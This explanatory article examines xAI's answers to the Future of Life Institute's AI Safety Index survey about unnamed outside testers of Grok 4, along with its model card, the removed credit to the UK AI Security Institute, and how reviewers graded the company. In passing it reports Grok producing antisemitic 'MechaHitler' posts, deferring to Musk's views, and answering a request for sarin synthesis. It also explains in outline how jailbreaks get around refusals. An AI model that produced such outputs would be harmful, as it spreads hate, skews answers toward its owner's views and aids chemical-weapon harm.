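# xAI's unnamed external testers for Grok 4 in the FLI AI Safety Index

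## Before the disclosure: the FLI survey and the release of Grok 4

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a family of language models that people use as a chatbot, on its own site and inside the social network X. Businesses reach the same models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model from other software. (The company has since changed its name: the document it issued with a newer model in August 2026 is SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.) Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025.

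The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. In its recurring AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades AI companies on their safety practices, from A+ to F. FLI sends each company a questionnaire for the Index. In autumn 2025 xAI answered that outside organisations had tested Grok 4 before release, but it did not name them. A few months earlier, it had told FLI that it commissioned no such tests for its previous model, Grok 3. Between these two statements, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety results, and six weeks later it issued a document that relied on an outside test for one of its main safety claims.

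### Why outside testing matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer usually designs these tests, runs them, and decides what to publish about them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) explains that a company that controls both the tests and the disclosure has a reason to choose lenient conditions or underreport an alarming result, because such a result can delay a product. Readers of the published numbers can't tell whether that happened, because they don't know which tests the company dropped or how hard its staff tried to get a dangerous answer out of the model.

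External pre-deployment testing, in which outside organisations test a model before its public release, is a partial remedy. How much it helps depends on the terms. FLI asks who the testers are, what qualifies them, what access they had and for how long, whether the company paid them, and whether they can publish without its permission. By those standards, even the better cases in the summer edition were weak. OpenAI named five outside testers of o3, but they worked under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI had the final say on which of their findings went into its report. Google DeepMind mentioned outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no details about them, so xAI would not be the first large developer to leave its testers anonymous.

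The type of access matters as much as the identity of the tester. Developers train public chatbots to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that block certain questions or answers. A tester who asks such a chatbot how to culture a dangerous virus will probably get a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training or filters. It attempts whatever the tester asks, so a poor answer is much better evidence that the model lacks the capability.

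This matters because users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train the refusals away. A test of the public product measures the model's capability and safeguards together, as they stood on the day of the test. FLI's reviewers singled out Anthropic and OpenAI for assessing helpful-only versions of their models and called it a notable best practice.

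### How the company survey works

FLI emailed the survey for the summer edition to seven companies on 28 May 2025 and gave them until 17 June to reply. It had 34 questions, most of them multiple choice with space for a short explanation. They mainly covered whistleblowing policies, outside testing, and the use of models inside the company, on which companies publish little. Participation was voluntary, and companies could skip any question. FLI told them not to include confidential information because it planned to publish the answers in full after the grading. Only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI replied.

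Six of the questions concerned external pre-deployment testing. FLI first asked whether the company had commissioned at least one independent organisation, with no financial or governance ties to it, to test the model for dangerous capabilities before public release. FLI asked companies that ticked "Yes" to list the testers and the risks each had examined, and supplied a sample entry to show the format. Companies that ticked "No" skipped the other five questions.

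One of those five was about the highest level of access that any outside tester had received. FLI offered these options, from the shallowest to the deepest:

- the ordinary API, with the filters that normal users face;
- the API with safety filters switched off;
- a helpful-only model or a base model (the raw product of the initial training on text, before any training in how to behave);
- the ability to train the model further, with no safety checks on that training;
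- direct access to the model's weights or internal computations.

Another question was about the longest continuous period of access, with options from under a week to over five weeks. The remaining three were about publication rights, limits on the number of requests, and whether the company kept records of what testers typed.

FLI asked for the highest access given to any tester and the longest period given to any tester. These could be different testers. A company that gave one organisation a helpful-only model for two days, and another the filtered product for six weeks, could truthfully select a high option on both questions. A list of testers with each one's terms would make this clear, but the form did not require one.

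FLI also has no means of verifying company claims and must assume that official reports are true, which it acknowledges in the Index as a significant limitation. A survey answer is therefore evidence of what a company was willing to put on record. It has some value because a false answer could embarrass the company later, but nobody has audited it.

### xAI's answer in summer 2025

xAI ticked "No". In the table of answers that the Future of Life Institute printed, the company reports that it commissioned no external pre-deployment testing, and its cells for the five follow-up questions are empty. FLI's grading sheet, the table of evidence that reviewers receive before they grade, agrees: under outside testing, the entry for xAI is "None reported".

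The answer concerns Grok 3, because FLI had specified each company's most capable publicly available model and Grok 4 was still three weeks from release when the survey closed. So the "No" doesn't contradict what xAI told FLI in the autumn about Grok 4. But if outside testers had Grok 4 for more than five weeks before 9 July, as xAI later reported, their access began by early June, while the summer survey was still open. xAI would then have reported no outside tests of Grok 3 at about the time outsiders were testing Grok 4, though the form did not require it to mention those tests.

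The "No" refers only to whether xAI commissioned independent organisations to test Grok 3 before release, so xAI's own staff may still have tested it. FLI had no evidence either way, as it found no model card for Grok 3 and no safety evaluations in the launch announcement.

Zhipu AI gave the kind of answer that xAI would give later. It ticked "Yes" but wrote that it preferred not to name the organisations. It also wrote that it *intends* to share its model with evaluators, although the question was about tests already done on a released model. It then reported more than three weeks of access with the safety filters off. FLI's grading sheet lists "None reported" for Zhipu AI under outside testing, the same entry xAI got for answering "No".

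OpenAI filled in the form as FLI intended. It named the US and UK government AI safety institutes and three private organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs), and said what each had examined. It also reported helpful-only access and said the longest test period was between two and three weeks.

### Grok 4 arrives without a model card

Musk and his team presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream on the night of Wednesday 9 July. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Musk called the model "better than Ph.D. level" and that the presenters did not address Grok's posts on X from the day before, in which it made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". An earlier version of Grok had produced those posts.

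Other leading developers usually accompany a major release with a model card, also called a system card, which reports the model's tests, results and limits. xAI published none with Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, an article for *Fortune*, wrote that the company did not answer her questions about whether a card existed or would be published. She also noted that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers agreed to disclose what their models can do and to be open about how they assess the risks.

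Researchers at rival laboratories objected publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai's *Futurism* article *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”*. Barak complained that there was no system card and no information about any dangerous-capability evaluation. He said that Grok would give advice on chemical weapons and that he couldn't tell whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and said it broke with what other major laboratories do.

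Barak and Marks both worked for competitors of xAI, which Barak acknowledged in his post. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had each released models before the accompanying cards were ready. He thought those cases differed because the two companies at least tested their models before release and wrote up the findings, whereas "xAI does not."

That last claim went further than the evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. He gave no results. Nolan and Al-Sibai both describe his reply as concerning tests by xAI itself, and neither reports that he mentioned an outside tester. If several weeks of outside testing had just ended, it would have been the obvious thing to mention. Still, the omission isn't strong evidence that no such testing took place, because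 a short post on X leaves little room for a full account, and an adviser may not have been free to discuss the company's arrangements with other organisations.

Users found problems that xAI had not documented. When they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a political subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" joke and repeated it. xAI acknowledged both faults and changed the model's instructions to correct them.

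### The model card of August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. For its tests of dangerous capabilities xAI removed the model's safeguards, and it reports these results:

| Test | What it measures | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text questions only | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
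| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in biology lab protocols | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 87% | 88% | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 83% | 85% | – |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 79% | – | – |
| CyBench | Solving 40 hacking challenges without hints | 43% | – | – |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulating another model into saying a codeword | 12% | – | – |

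On the virology test, both versions of Grok 4 scored more than two and a half times as high as human experts, and xAI names biology as its area of highest concern. It cautions that such tests measure knowledge, so a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development but not necessarily a greater risk. xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear capabilities, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information and materials. It reports nothing on whether Grok 4 could speed up AI research, a capability that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested for in their own models.

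The card partly supports Hendrycks, since it shows that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations by August. It doesn't establish that xAI ran them before 9 July. xAI gives no dates for the tests, and it describes the models in the card as the ones "now available to our customers", meaning the August versions. xAI also doesn't explain what removing the safeguards involved. Its main safeguards were standing instructions to the model and filters on what users type, and an engineer can switch off both. Doing so would leave any refusal training in place, so it would not produce a helpful-only model.

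xAI concedes that Grok 4 has the capability to help with biological and chemical weapons, so its case for safety there rests on the safeguards. It reports that Grok 4 answered 0% of the harmful requests in its test set, and at most 1% when a jailbreak accompanied them. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the newsletter of AI Lab Watch (Zach Stein-Perlman's project for evaluating AI companies), reports that after the card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for the synthesis of sarin, a nerve agent, and began to refuse only later. The post's author suspects that xAI's test set contained only requests in which the user states a wish to do harm. This fits xAI's own statement that it built the set from queries "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes.

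Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its Azure cloud customers, also ran its own evaluations. Its Azure catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4*, reports a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests than for the other models Microsoft evaluated and offers the same way. So at least one named company outside xAI tested Grok 4 and published the results, though that company distributes the model and gives no sign of having tested it before the July release.

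For cyberattacks, xAI instead argues that Grok 4 is not capable enough to be a serious danger. It cites "third-party testing" that it says showed the model's ability to carry out a complete attack remained below that of a human professional. The current text does not identify the third party, describe the tester's access, or give the date of the test.

According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the sentence in the first version of the card credited the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the card's date of 20 August. It also deleted a paragraph on AISI's work, which the post reproduces. In that paragraph, xAI wrote that AISI had examined chemical and biological risks and autonomous cyberattacks, and that its results largely confirmed xAI's own. A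 version of Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much as other leading models did. It was about as capable as its rivals at cyberattacks, but performed worse than professionals in a realistic exercise that required linking several exploits.

xAI deleted the less comfortable half of the finding, about weapons and non-experts, along with the tester's name. The post's author did not know why, and found it "somewhat suspicious" that the company dropped the name but kept the reassuring half. There are innocent explanations, for instance that AISI may not have approved the wording.

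If the quotation is accurate, AISI is the obvious candidate for one of the testers xAI later declined to name. The deleted paragraph is not enough to confirm this, because it is xAI's summary of AISI's work rather than a statement by AISI. It also contains no dates, so AISI could have done its testing before the July release or in the six weeks between the release and the card.

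## What xAI told FLI in autumn 2025, and what it left out

FLI emailed the survey for the winter edition of the Index on 13 October 2025 and asked for answers by 31 October. It kept the summer questions so that readers could compare a company's answers over time, but asked about newer models, which for xAI now meant Grok 4. Five of the eight companies replied: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that had answered in the summer as Zhipu AI. FLI published the Index and the answers on 2 December. In the press release, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the replies "a win for transparency".

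xAI had ticked "No" in the summer when FLI asked whether it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 3. For Grok 4 it ticked "Yes".

### xAI's answers on outside testing

As in the summer, the "Yes" option came with an instruction to list the testers and the risks they had covered. In the Future of Life Institute's appendix of answers, xAI's cell contains only the text of that option, including the instruction, and lists no testers or risks. xAI picked one option for each of the five follow-up questions and added no comments.

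xAI told FLI that its external testers had "helpful-only" or base model access, the middle of FLI's five levels. No company reported granting deeper access. FLI's reviewers had praised this kind of access at Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer, but xAI had not described a helpful-only or base version of Grok 4 in its model card. In FLI's grading sheet, the entries on techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities include helpful-only versions for Anthropic and OpenAI, while xAI's entry is "Not Mentioned".

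FLI's option covers both helpful-only models and base models, and xAI did not indicate which it meant. Unlike a helpful-only model, a base model has not learned to follow instructions, so a tester has to work harder to find out what it can do, and a poor result is harder to interpret.

xAI picked "more than five weeks", the longest option, for the length of access. That option has no upper limit, so the period could have been 36 days or three months. It also refers to how long a tester could use the model, which may be much longer than the time the tester spent on it.

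FLI offered four options for the volume of requests: no limits, higher limits than for paying customers, the same limits, and lower ones. xAI chose the higher limits, which were still capped, but didn't state the cap. Testers often run thousands of automated prompts or give a model many attempts at the same hacking problem, and a low cap would rule that out.

xAI also answered that it neither logged nor retained what testers typed and what the model replied. FLI's other options were that the company did keep such records, or some other arrangement. A developer that keeps a tester's questions could train its next model on them, and the test would then measure little more than memory. The voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a promise not to store or analyse this material without the tester's permission. There is a cost, though. If xAI kept no transcripts, it can't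 produce them as evidence that the tests took place, and only the testers could show what they asked and what Grok 4 answered.

FLI asked companies how they handled publication of external testers' findings, offering six arrangements plus "other" and telling them to select all that applied. A company could let testers publish after release without its approval, let them publish after it had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, or promise to reproduce an independent report in full in its model card. It could also publish a redacted report itself, write its own summary, or keep the findings internal. xAI selected only the second option, which lets testers publish after company review and possible redaction. No tester is publicly known to have published findings under this arrangement.

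xAI did not tick "own summary", although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did. Yet its August model card contains exactly that, a short summary of a third party's findings on cyberattacks. If this third party had been one of the pre-release testers, xAI should have ticked the option. Perhaps the third party tested Grok 4 only after the release, which would weaken the case that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers in the survey. Or perhaps whoever completed the form for xAI picked one option and moved on. Since xAI answered so briefly throughout, it would be unwise to rest much on the missing tick.

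### Tests before internal use

Companies usually use a new model themselves before the public can. FLI distinguishes development access, limited to the teams building or testing the model, from broad internal deployment, when many teams use it for normal work. Broad internal deployment carries its own risks because it is usually the first time a highly capable system works on longer tasks in contact with the outside world, and because a model that behaves badly could interfere with the company's own safety research.

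FLI asked whether outside tests had finished before or after broad internal deployment. Companies could also answer that only some had finished before it, namely those on cyberattacks, situational awareness (what a model knows about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) and scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). xAI answered that all its outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment. OpenAI answered that its outside tests had finished afterwards, so xAI reported the more cautious practice on this point.

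FLI next asked what safety testing the company requires before broad internal deployment. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) table of answers on internal use, xAI's reply is "No formal risk management requirements for internal deployments". The Future of Life Institute (2025) table for the summer edition records the same reply. By xAI's own account, then, it had no formal requirement to wait for the outside testers before deploying Grok 4 internally, and it would have none for the next model. This is consistent with what xAI reported about Grok 4, because a company can do more than its rules require.

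xAI did report two safeguards for internal use. It applies protections against misuse while the model is running, and it gives staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time and for a legitimate research need. The restriction on helpful-only models fits its answer about the testers, since both imply that xAI had such models. In the summer, xAI had ticked only the logging of internal use, which it did not tick in the autumn.

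### What is missing

xAI left out a good deal that a reader would need in order to judge the tests:

- the names of the testers;
- how many there were;
- which risks they examined;
- what they found;
- when they started and finished;
- which version or versions of Grok 4 they had;
- whether xAI paid them.

FLI had directly asked only for the names and the risks, though a complete list of names would also have shown the number of testers. In its questions on outside testing, FLI did not ask for findings, dates or the version, so xAI did not leave a question unanswered by omitting them, although it could have added them in the comment box at the end of the section. FLI also did not ask about payment, which is odd because it lists compensation among the things its reviewers should consider.

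The testers' names are the most important omission, because knowing them would make several of the other gaps easier to fill. By ticking "Yes", xAI asserted that its testers had no financial or governance ties to it, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing who they were. A government institute would easily meet that condition, but a small consultancy that gets most of its income from xAI would not, nor would a nonprofit with an xAI executive on its board.

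Even if xAI had named its testers, it would not be entirely clear what counts as a financial tie. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and still answered "Yes". OpenAI wrote in its summer answer that it had paid some private consultants but did not make payment depend on what they found (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Both companies evidently thought testers could be paid and still be independent. xAI may have thought so too, or it may have paid nobody.

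xAI did not list the risks that were tested, so the scope of the tests is almost entirely unknown. FLI asked about the dangerous capabilities or tendencies that the company had made a priority. xAI's model card names biology as its area of highest concern, but the "Yes" would be just as true if the only outside test had been about cyberattacks. Five weeks with a helpful-only model would be a serious opportunity for a team of virologists, but a firm that tries out jailbreaks would use that access differently.

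### How the other companies answered

All five companies that replied said they had commissioned outside tests. OpenAI gave by far the fullest answer. For GPT-5, it named the US and UK government institutes and several private organisations, and said what most of them had examined. METR, for example, measured how well the model could act on its own, and SecureBio measured its biological capabilities. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its testers, and listed the risk areas the tests had covered.

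Anthropic named nobody on the form but referred FLI to its published system cards and online transparency pages. FLI's staff could use this public material to record on the grading sheet that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, and that the UK institute had received an early version on 22 September 2025.

This time Z.ai named one tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and described the subject of the tests only as "General Safety Issues".

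The main answers compare as follows. A dash means that the company did not answer.

| Company and model | Who the testers were | Deepest access | Longest access | Outside tests finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Named | Helpful-only or base model | Over 2 weeks | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reference to published documents | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three named | API with safety filters off | Over 3 weeks | – |
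| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | One named | Helpful-only or base model | Over 3 weeks | Only those on cyberattacks, situational awareness and scheming |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | Yes |

xAI reported the longest access of any company, access as deep as any, and the most cautious order of events. It was also the only one that neither named a tester nor pointed to a document that did.

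xAI didn't pick the most favourable option everywhere. Z.ai reported no limits on requests and let its testers publish without approval, while xAI reported a cap and a right to review and redact. xAI also admitted to having no formal requirements for internal use. A company inventing answers to improve its grade could easily have done better, which is a modest reason to think that somebody at xAI answered from knowledge of real arrangements. It's less help on whether that person applied FLI's definitions of an independent organisation and a dangerous-capability test.

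### Working out the dates

xAI gave no dates, but its answers imply a latest possible start. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, and five weeks before that was 4 June. If a tester had more than five weeks of continuous access before the release, the access must have begun by about 4 June.

If the tester's access ended when the tests did, it must have begun before 4 June, because xAI also reported that the tests finished before broad internal deployment. If many of xAI's teams began using Grok 4 for normal work one week before the public did, the tests would have ended by 2 July and begun by 28 May, the day FLI sent out its summer survey. With two weeks of broad internal use, they would have begun by 21 May. But a tester could also have finished the work early and kept the access until launch, in which case 4 June remains the latest start date.

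The calculation depends on xAI having counted only the time before release. Google DeepMind said in a comment that its outside testers gave it interim findings before launch and continued testing afterwards. A company that works this way might count the whole period, although FLI asked about access for pre-deployment testing. If xAI counted time after release, its testers could have started later than 4 June. That would be hard to reconcile with its answer that all the tests were complete before broad internal use, unless most of xAI's own teams got Grok 4 only after the public did.

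None of these dates is implausible, since a developer that plans to release a model in early July will normally have a version ready for testing by late May. The dates also let anyone who wants to check the claim ask specifically who had access to an unreleased Grok model in the first days of June.

### Which Grok 4 the testers had

Later in the survey, under general safety practices, FLI asked whether the company had released the same version of its flagship model that it put through the final round of safety evaluations. xAI answered "Yes". In the grading sheet, FLI placed this answer in the cell about xAI's outside testing, right after the statement that the outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment. A reviewer could easily have concluded that the outside testers tested the released model.

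xAI's answer does not establish that. FLI's question was about the final round of safety evaluations, whoever carried them out, and a company's own staff can run that round after the outsiders have gone. OpenAI also answered "Yes", and explained that it had run all the *internal* evaluations in its system card on the final version of GPT-5. It had given its outside testers early versions as well as the final candidates. xAI could have worked in a similar way, or it could have given its testers nothing but an early version.

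The helpful-only answer also implies that a tester with that access had a different version from the public model, at least for part of the work, because the public model is not helpful-only. The relevance of the test results depends on how close that version was to the finished Grok 4 in everything but refusals. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and it can become more capable in those weeks. If that happened here, a reassuring result from late May would be weaker evidence about the model released in July, and readers can't tell how much weaker because xAI gave no date or version.

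### Reasons for leaving out the names

xAI gave FLI no reason for the omission. In the summer, Zhipu AI had at least written that it preferred not to identify its testers, so readers knew that it was withholding the names on purpose. With xAI they can't be sure even of that.

The rest of xAI's form suggests that it may have been in the habit of ticking boxes without explaining its answers. It reported an unpublished whistleblowing policy without giving the reason for keeping it private, and described its safety framework as substantially implemented without listing the parts still to come. FLI had requested both details. However, according to AI Lab Watch, xAI had already removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from its model card in August. That deliberate edit suggests that xAI had some reason to be careful about naming at least one organisation.

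A company might withhold its testers' names for several legitimate reasons, though xAI has given none of them. xAI's contracts with the testers might forbid either side to disclose the relationship, and FLI had told companies not to include confidential information in their answers. Security might also be a concern, because people who want to use a model without safeguards might target an organisation that has access to one. Or the testers might have asked for anonymity. Grok had posted antisemitic remarks the day before the launch, and an organisation that had examined one narrow risk might not want its name taken as an endorsement of the whole model.

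Each of these reasons has limits. OpenAI named its testers even though they also worked under non-disclosure agreements, so keeping the work confidential doesn't require hiding that it took place. By October the pre-release tests had been over for at least three months, so the security argument would apply only to testers who still had access or expected to get it again. A tester's own wish for anonymity deserves more weight, but it's less persuasive as a reason to leave a whole group unnamed than to leave out one tester, and xAI did not claim that any tester had asked for anonymity.

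xAI was also willing to work with a named outsider when the subject was how clever Grok 4 is. Scientific American reports that xAI contacted the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains tests of general reasoning, with Grok 4's results. The foundation then tested the model on a dataset that xAI did not have and confirmed them. Its president, Greg Kamradt, explained the procedure to the magazine. This was not a safety test, and an organisation that runs a public leaderboard has its own reasons to go on record. Still, a reader who doubts the score knows whom to ask.

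The same is possible with safety tests even when the developer controls publication. OpenAI's contract with METR required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish results from the period before GPT-5's release. METR published its report and noted that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. That may not satisfy every reader, but it gives them METR's account as well as OpenAI's. xAI reported a similar review arrangement but did not name a tester who could confirm how it worked in practice.

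When a company names its tester, other people can also add facts that the company left out. Z.ai named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, so FLI could tell its reviewers that the academy is subordinate to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Reviewers could then judge how independent the academy was likely to be.

Even if xAI could not name its testers, it could have used FLI's form to say roughly who they were and what they had looked for in Grok 4. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 does this without naming the individual testers. It describes them as civil society and commercial organisations chosen for their expertise, and lists the areas they covered: autonomous systems, cybersecurity, societal risk, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

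## How FLI's reviewers and other critics graded xAI

FLI stopped collecting evidence for the winter Index on 8 November 2025. Two days later it sent the grading sheets and survey answers to eight outside experts, who had until 20 November to grade the companies. They gave xAI a D overall. FLI doesn't ask for a separate grade on outside testing, so readers can't tell from the Index how much reporting the tests raised xAI's grade or leaving out the testers' names lowered it.

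### How FLI calculates the grades

The panel included computer scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and people who work on policy, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The Future of Life Institute says it chose the panelists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

The Index has 35 indicators in six domains. For each indicator, FLI's staff collect facts about one practice, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Each reviewer then gives the company one letter grade per domain, deciding how much weight each indicator deserves. FLI converts the letters to numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B, and so on down to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3). It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain score, then averages the six domain scores for the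 overall score.

Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and each domain must have at least three reviewers. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed about xAI.

Outside testing belongs to the Risk Assessment domain, which has six indicators:

- the company's own dangerous-capability evaluations;
- its techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities;
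- controlled trials that measure how much a model helps people cause harm;
- independent review of the company's own evaluations;
- external pre-deployment testing;
- bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

If every reviewer weighted these equally, outside testing would make up a sixth of the domain score and a thirty-sixth of the overall score. In practice a reviewer could give it much more weight, or almost none.

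### xAI's grades

xAI came fourth out of eight companies. The table compares it with Z.ai and Meta, which finished just behind it, and with Anthropic, which came first.

| Domain | xAI | Z.ai | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D (1.18) | D+ (1.50) | D (1.18) | B (3.18) |
| Current Harms | F (0.57) | D (1.00) | D+ (1.33) | C+ (2.43) |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ (1.50) | D- (0.88) | D+ (1.62) | C+ (2.65) |
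| Existential Safety | F (0.40) | F (0.33) | F (0.33) | D (1.22) |
| Governance & Accountability | D (1.20) | D (1.08) | D (1.28) | B- (2.82) |
| Information Sharing | C (2.20) | C- (1.92) | D- (0.85) | A- (3.74) |
| Overall | D (1.17) | D (1.12) | D (1.10) | C+ (2.67) |

xAI's fourth place means little. Google DeepMind, in third, scored 2.08, while xAI led Z.ai by only 0.05. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them had marked xAI a full letter lower, its domain score would have dropped by a third of a point and its overall score by about 0.06, enough to erase that lead.

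xAI's best grade was for Information Sharing, but despite the name, none of the ten indicators in that domain concerns outside testing. They include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model, which voluntary commitments it has signed, and whether it returned FLI's survey. xAI could therefore earn credit for sending back the form, and a reviewer who wanted to mark it down for omitting the testers' names would have had to do so under Risk Assessment. FLI also noted in xAI's favour that Musk speaks openly and often about extreme risks from AI. Against it, FLI noted that xAI had signed only one chapter of the EU code of practice, the one on safety and security.

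xAI's F for Current Harms is based largely on tests of the released Grok 4 by outsiders whose names are public. One is HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. Grok 4 averaged 0.84 out of 1, the lowest of the six models with results. On the part that measures resistance to jailbreaks, it scored 0.40, against 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. These tests don't measure dangerous capabilities, so they can't replace the ones xAI reported in the survey.

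### What the names might have been worth

If naming its testers had raised xAI's Risk Assessment score by 0.32 to 1.50, the same as Z.ai's, its overall score would have risen by only about 0.05, because Risk Assessment is one of six domains. The new total of about 1.23 would still be a D. Judging by the published scores, a D+ starts at 1.3. To reach that through Risk Assessment alone, xAI would have needed a score of about 1.93 in that domain, a C-.

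Even a far larger improvement in outside testing might not have changed xAI's overall letter grade. If the reviewers weighted the six indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on outside testing would add 4/36, or 0.11, to the overall score and leave xAI just short of a D+. So a company that wanted a better overall grade had little reason to persuade its testers to go public.

Other low-scoring companies' grades give some idea of how the reviewers treated xAI's answer. FLI's grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud under all six Risk Assessment indicators. Both companies still scored 1.00, a D, although FLI's grading scale assigns an F for "no credible assessment". (The reviewers also had a summary of Chinese regulation, which may have made them more lenient.) xAI, which had published test results, ran a bug bounty, and reported outside testing, scored only 0.18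 higher.

Meta had no outside testing on record either, and it scored the same as xAI, even though FLI thought xAI's model card slightly more informative. The equal scores suggest that the reviewers gave xAI's survey answer little credit, but they don't prove it. Meta's bug bounty covers some attacks on the model itself, such as extracting its training data, whereas xAI's excludes the model's behaviour. A reviewer who cared a lot about bug bounties could have given xAI credit for its answer and still scored the two companies equally.

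Z.ai had no dangerous-capability results on record and no bug bounty, so the reviewers could credit it for little in this domain besides outside testing. It still scored 0.32 points more than xAI and half a point more than DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that an account of outside tests could impress the reviewers.

Z.ai's advantage over xAI may have little to do with naming its tester. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised Z.ai for letting testers publish without censorship and for having outside assessments done before broad internal deployment. xAI did not offer the first, but it reported the second more fully than Z.ai, which had claimed it only for certain kinds of test. FLI did not commend xAI for this, perhaps because the reviewers gave less weight to a claim about unnamed testers or because FLI's staff overlooked it when they wrote the summary.

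xAI's grade doesn't show whether the reviewers believed the company's claim about external testers, or whether the claim mattered to them. FLI's grading scale includes "no external review" in its description of a D, while a C allows for "little external input", so a reviewer who fully believed xAI might have leaned towards a C on that point. But the description of a D also includes weak methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, and xAI had disclosed nothing about its methods.

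### FLI's comments and the problem of verification

FLI credited xAI and Z.ai with sharing more about their risk assessment than they had in the summer. It wrote in its key findings that more companies "have conducted internal and external evaluations" of frontier AI risks. The claim about external evaluations overstates the evidence for xAI. FLI's staff were more careful on the grading sheet, where they wrote that xAI "has responded that external testing was commissioned", citing the survey and naming no evaluators. The reviewers could therefore see that this was the company's own unsupported statement, but the key findings alone don't give readers enough information to tell.

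As in the summer, FLI acknowledged that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. xAI's answer illustrates this problem, since the company may have arranged a thorough test and described it badly, or a superficial test that a fuller description would have exposed. FLI told the reviewers to focus on assessments that companies had carried out rather than on stated commitments, but its published method contains no rule on how much credit to give an uncorroborated answer, so one reviewer could have accepted xAI's answer in full while another ignored it.

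The reviewers also complained that outside testers across the industry are not truly independent. FLI listed xAI with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that acknowledge restrictions on what their testers may publish.

In its closing recommendations for each company, FLI advised xAI to make its risk assessments broader, more rigorous and more independent, to share more detail about its evaluation methods, and to bring in "meaningful external oversight". It also advised xAI to allow more pre-deployment testing for future models "than what was done for Grok4". FLI did not specifically ask xAI to name its testers.

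The advice about Grok 4 is puzzling, because xAI had reported the longest outside access of any company, and no other company received the same advice. FLI did not explain it. The reviewers may have been thinking of the amount of testing rather than the number of weeks. OpenAI gave its outside testers three weeks at most, but FLI's staff could list nine organisations, which had covered biology, cyberattacks, deception, jailbreaks and more. xAI named no testers or risks on the form, so its five weeks might have gone to a single organisation looking at a single risk, and a cautious reviewer had no reason to assume anything broader.

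Alternatively, whoever suggested the advice may not have believed the survey answer, or may have been thinking mainly of the July launch, when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. The phrase could also include xAI's own tests, although "allow" is an odd word for tests a company runs itself. The first explanation fits the rest of the Index best because it doesn't assume anyone missed or rejected what xAI wrote. Whichever explanation is right, "more than five weeks" did not persuade FLI that Grok 4 had enough testing before release.

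### Objections to FLI's method

FLI's report has no section for company replies, and FLI describes no stage at which companies could contest a draft grade. xAI's contribution to the Index was the survey form, which it returned before grading began.

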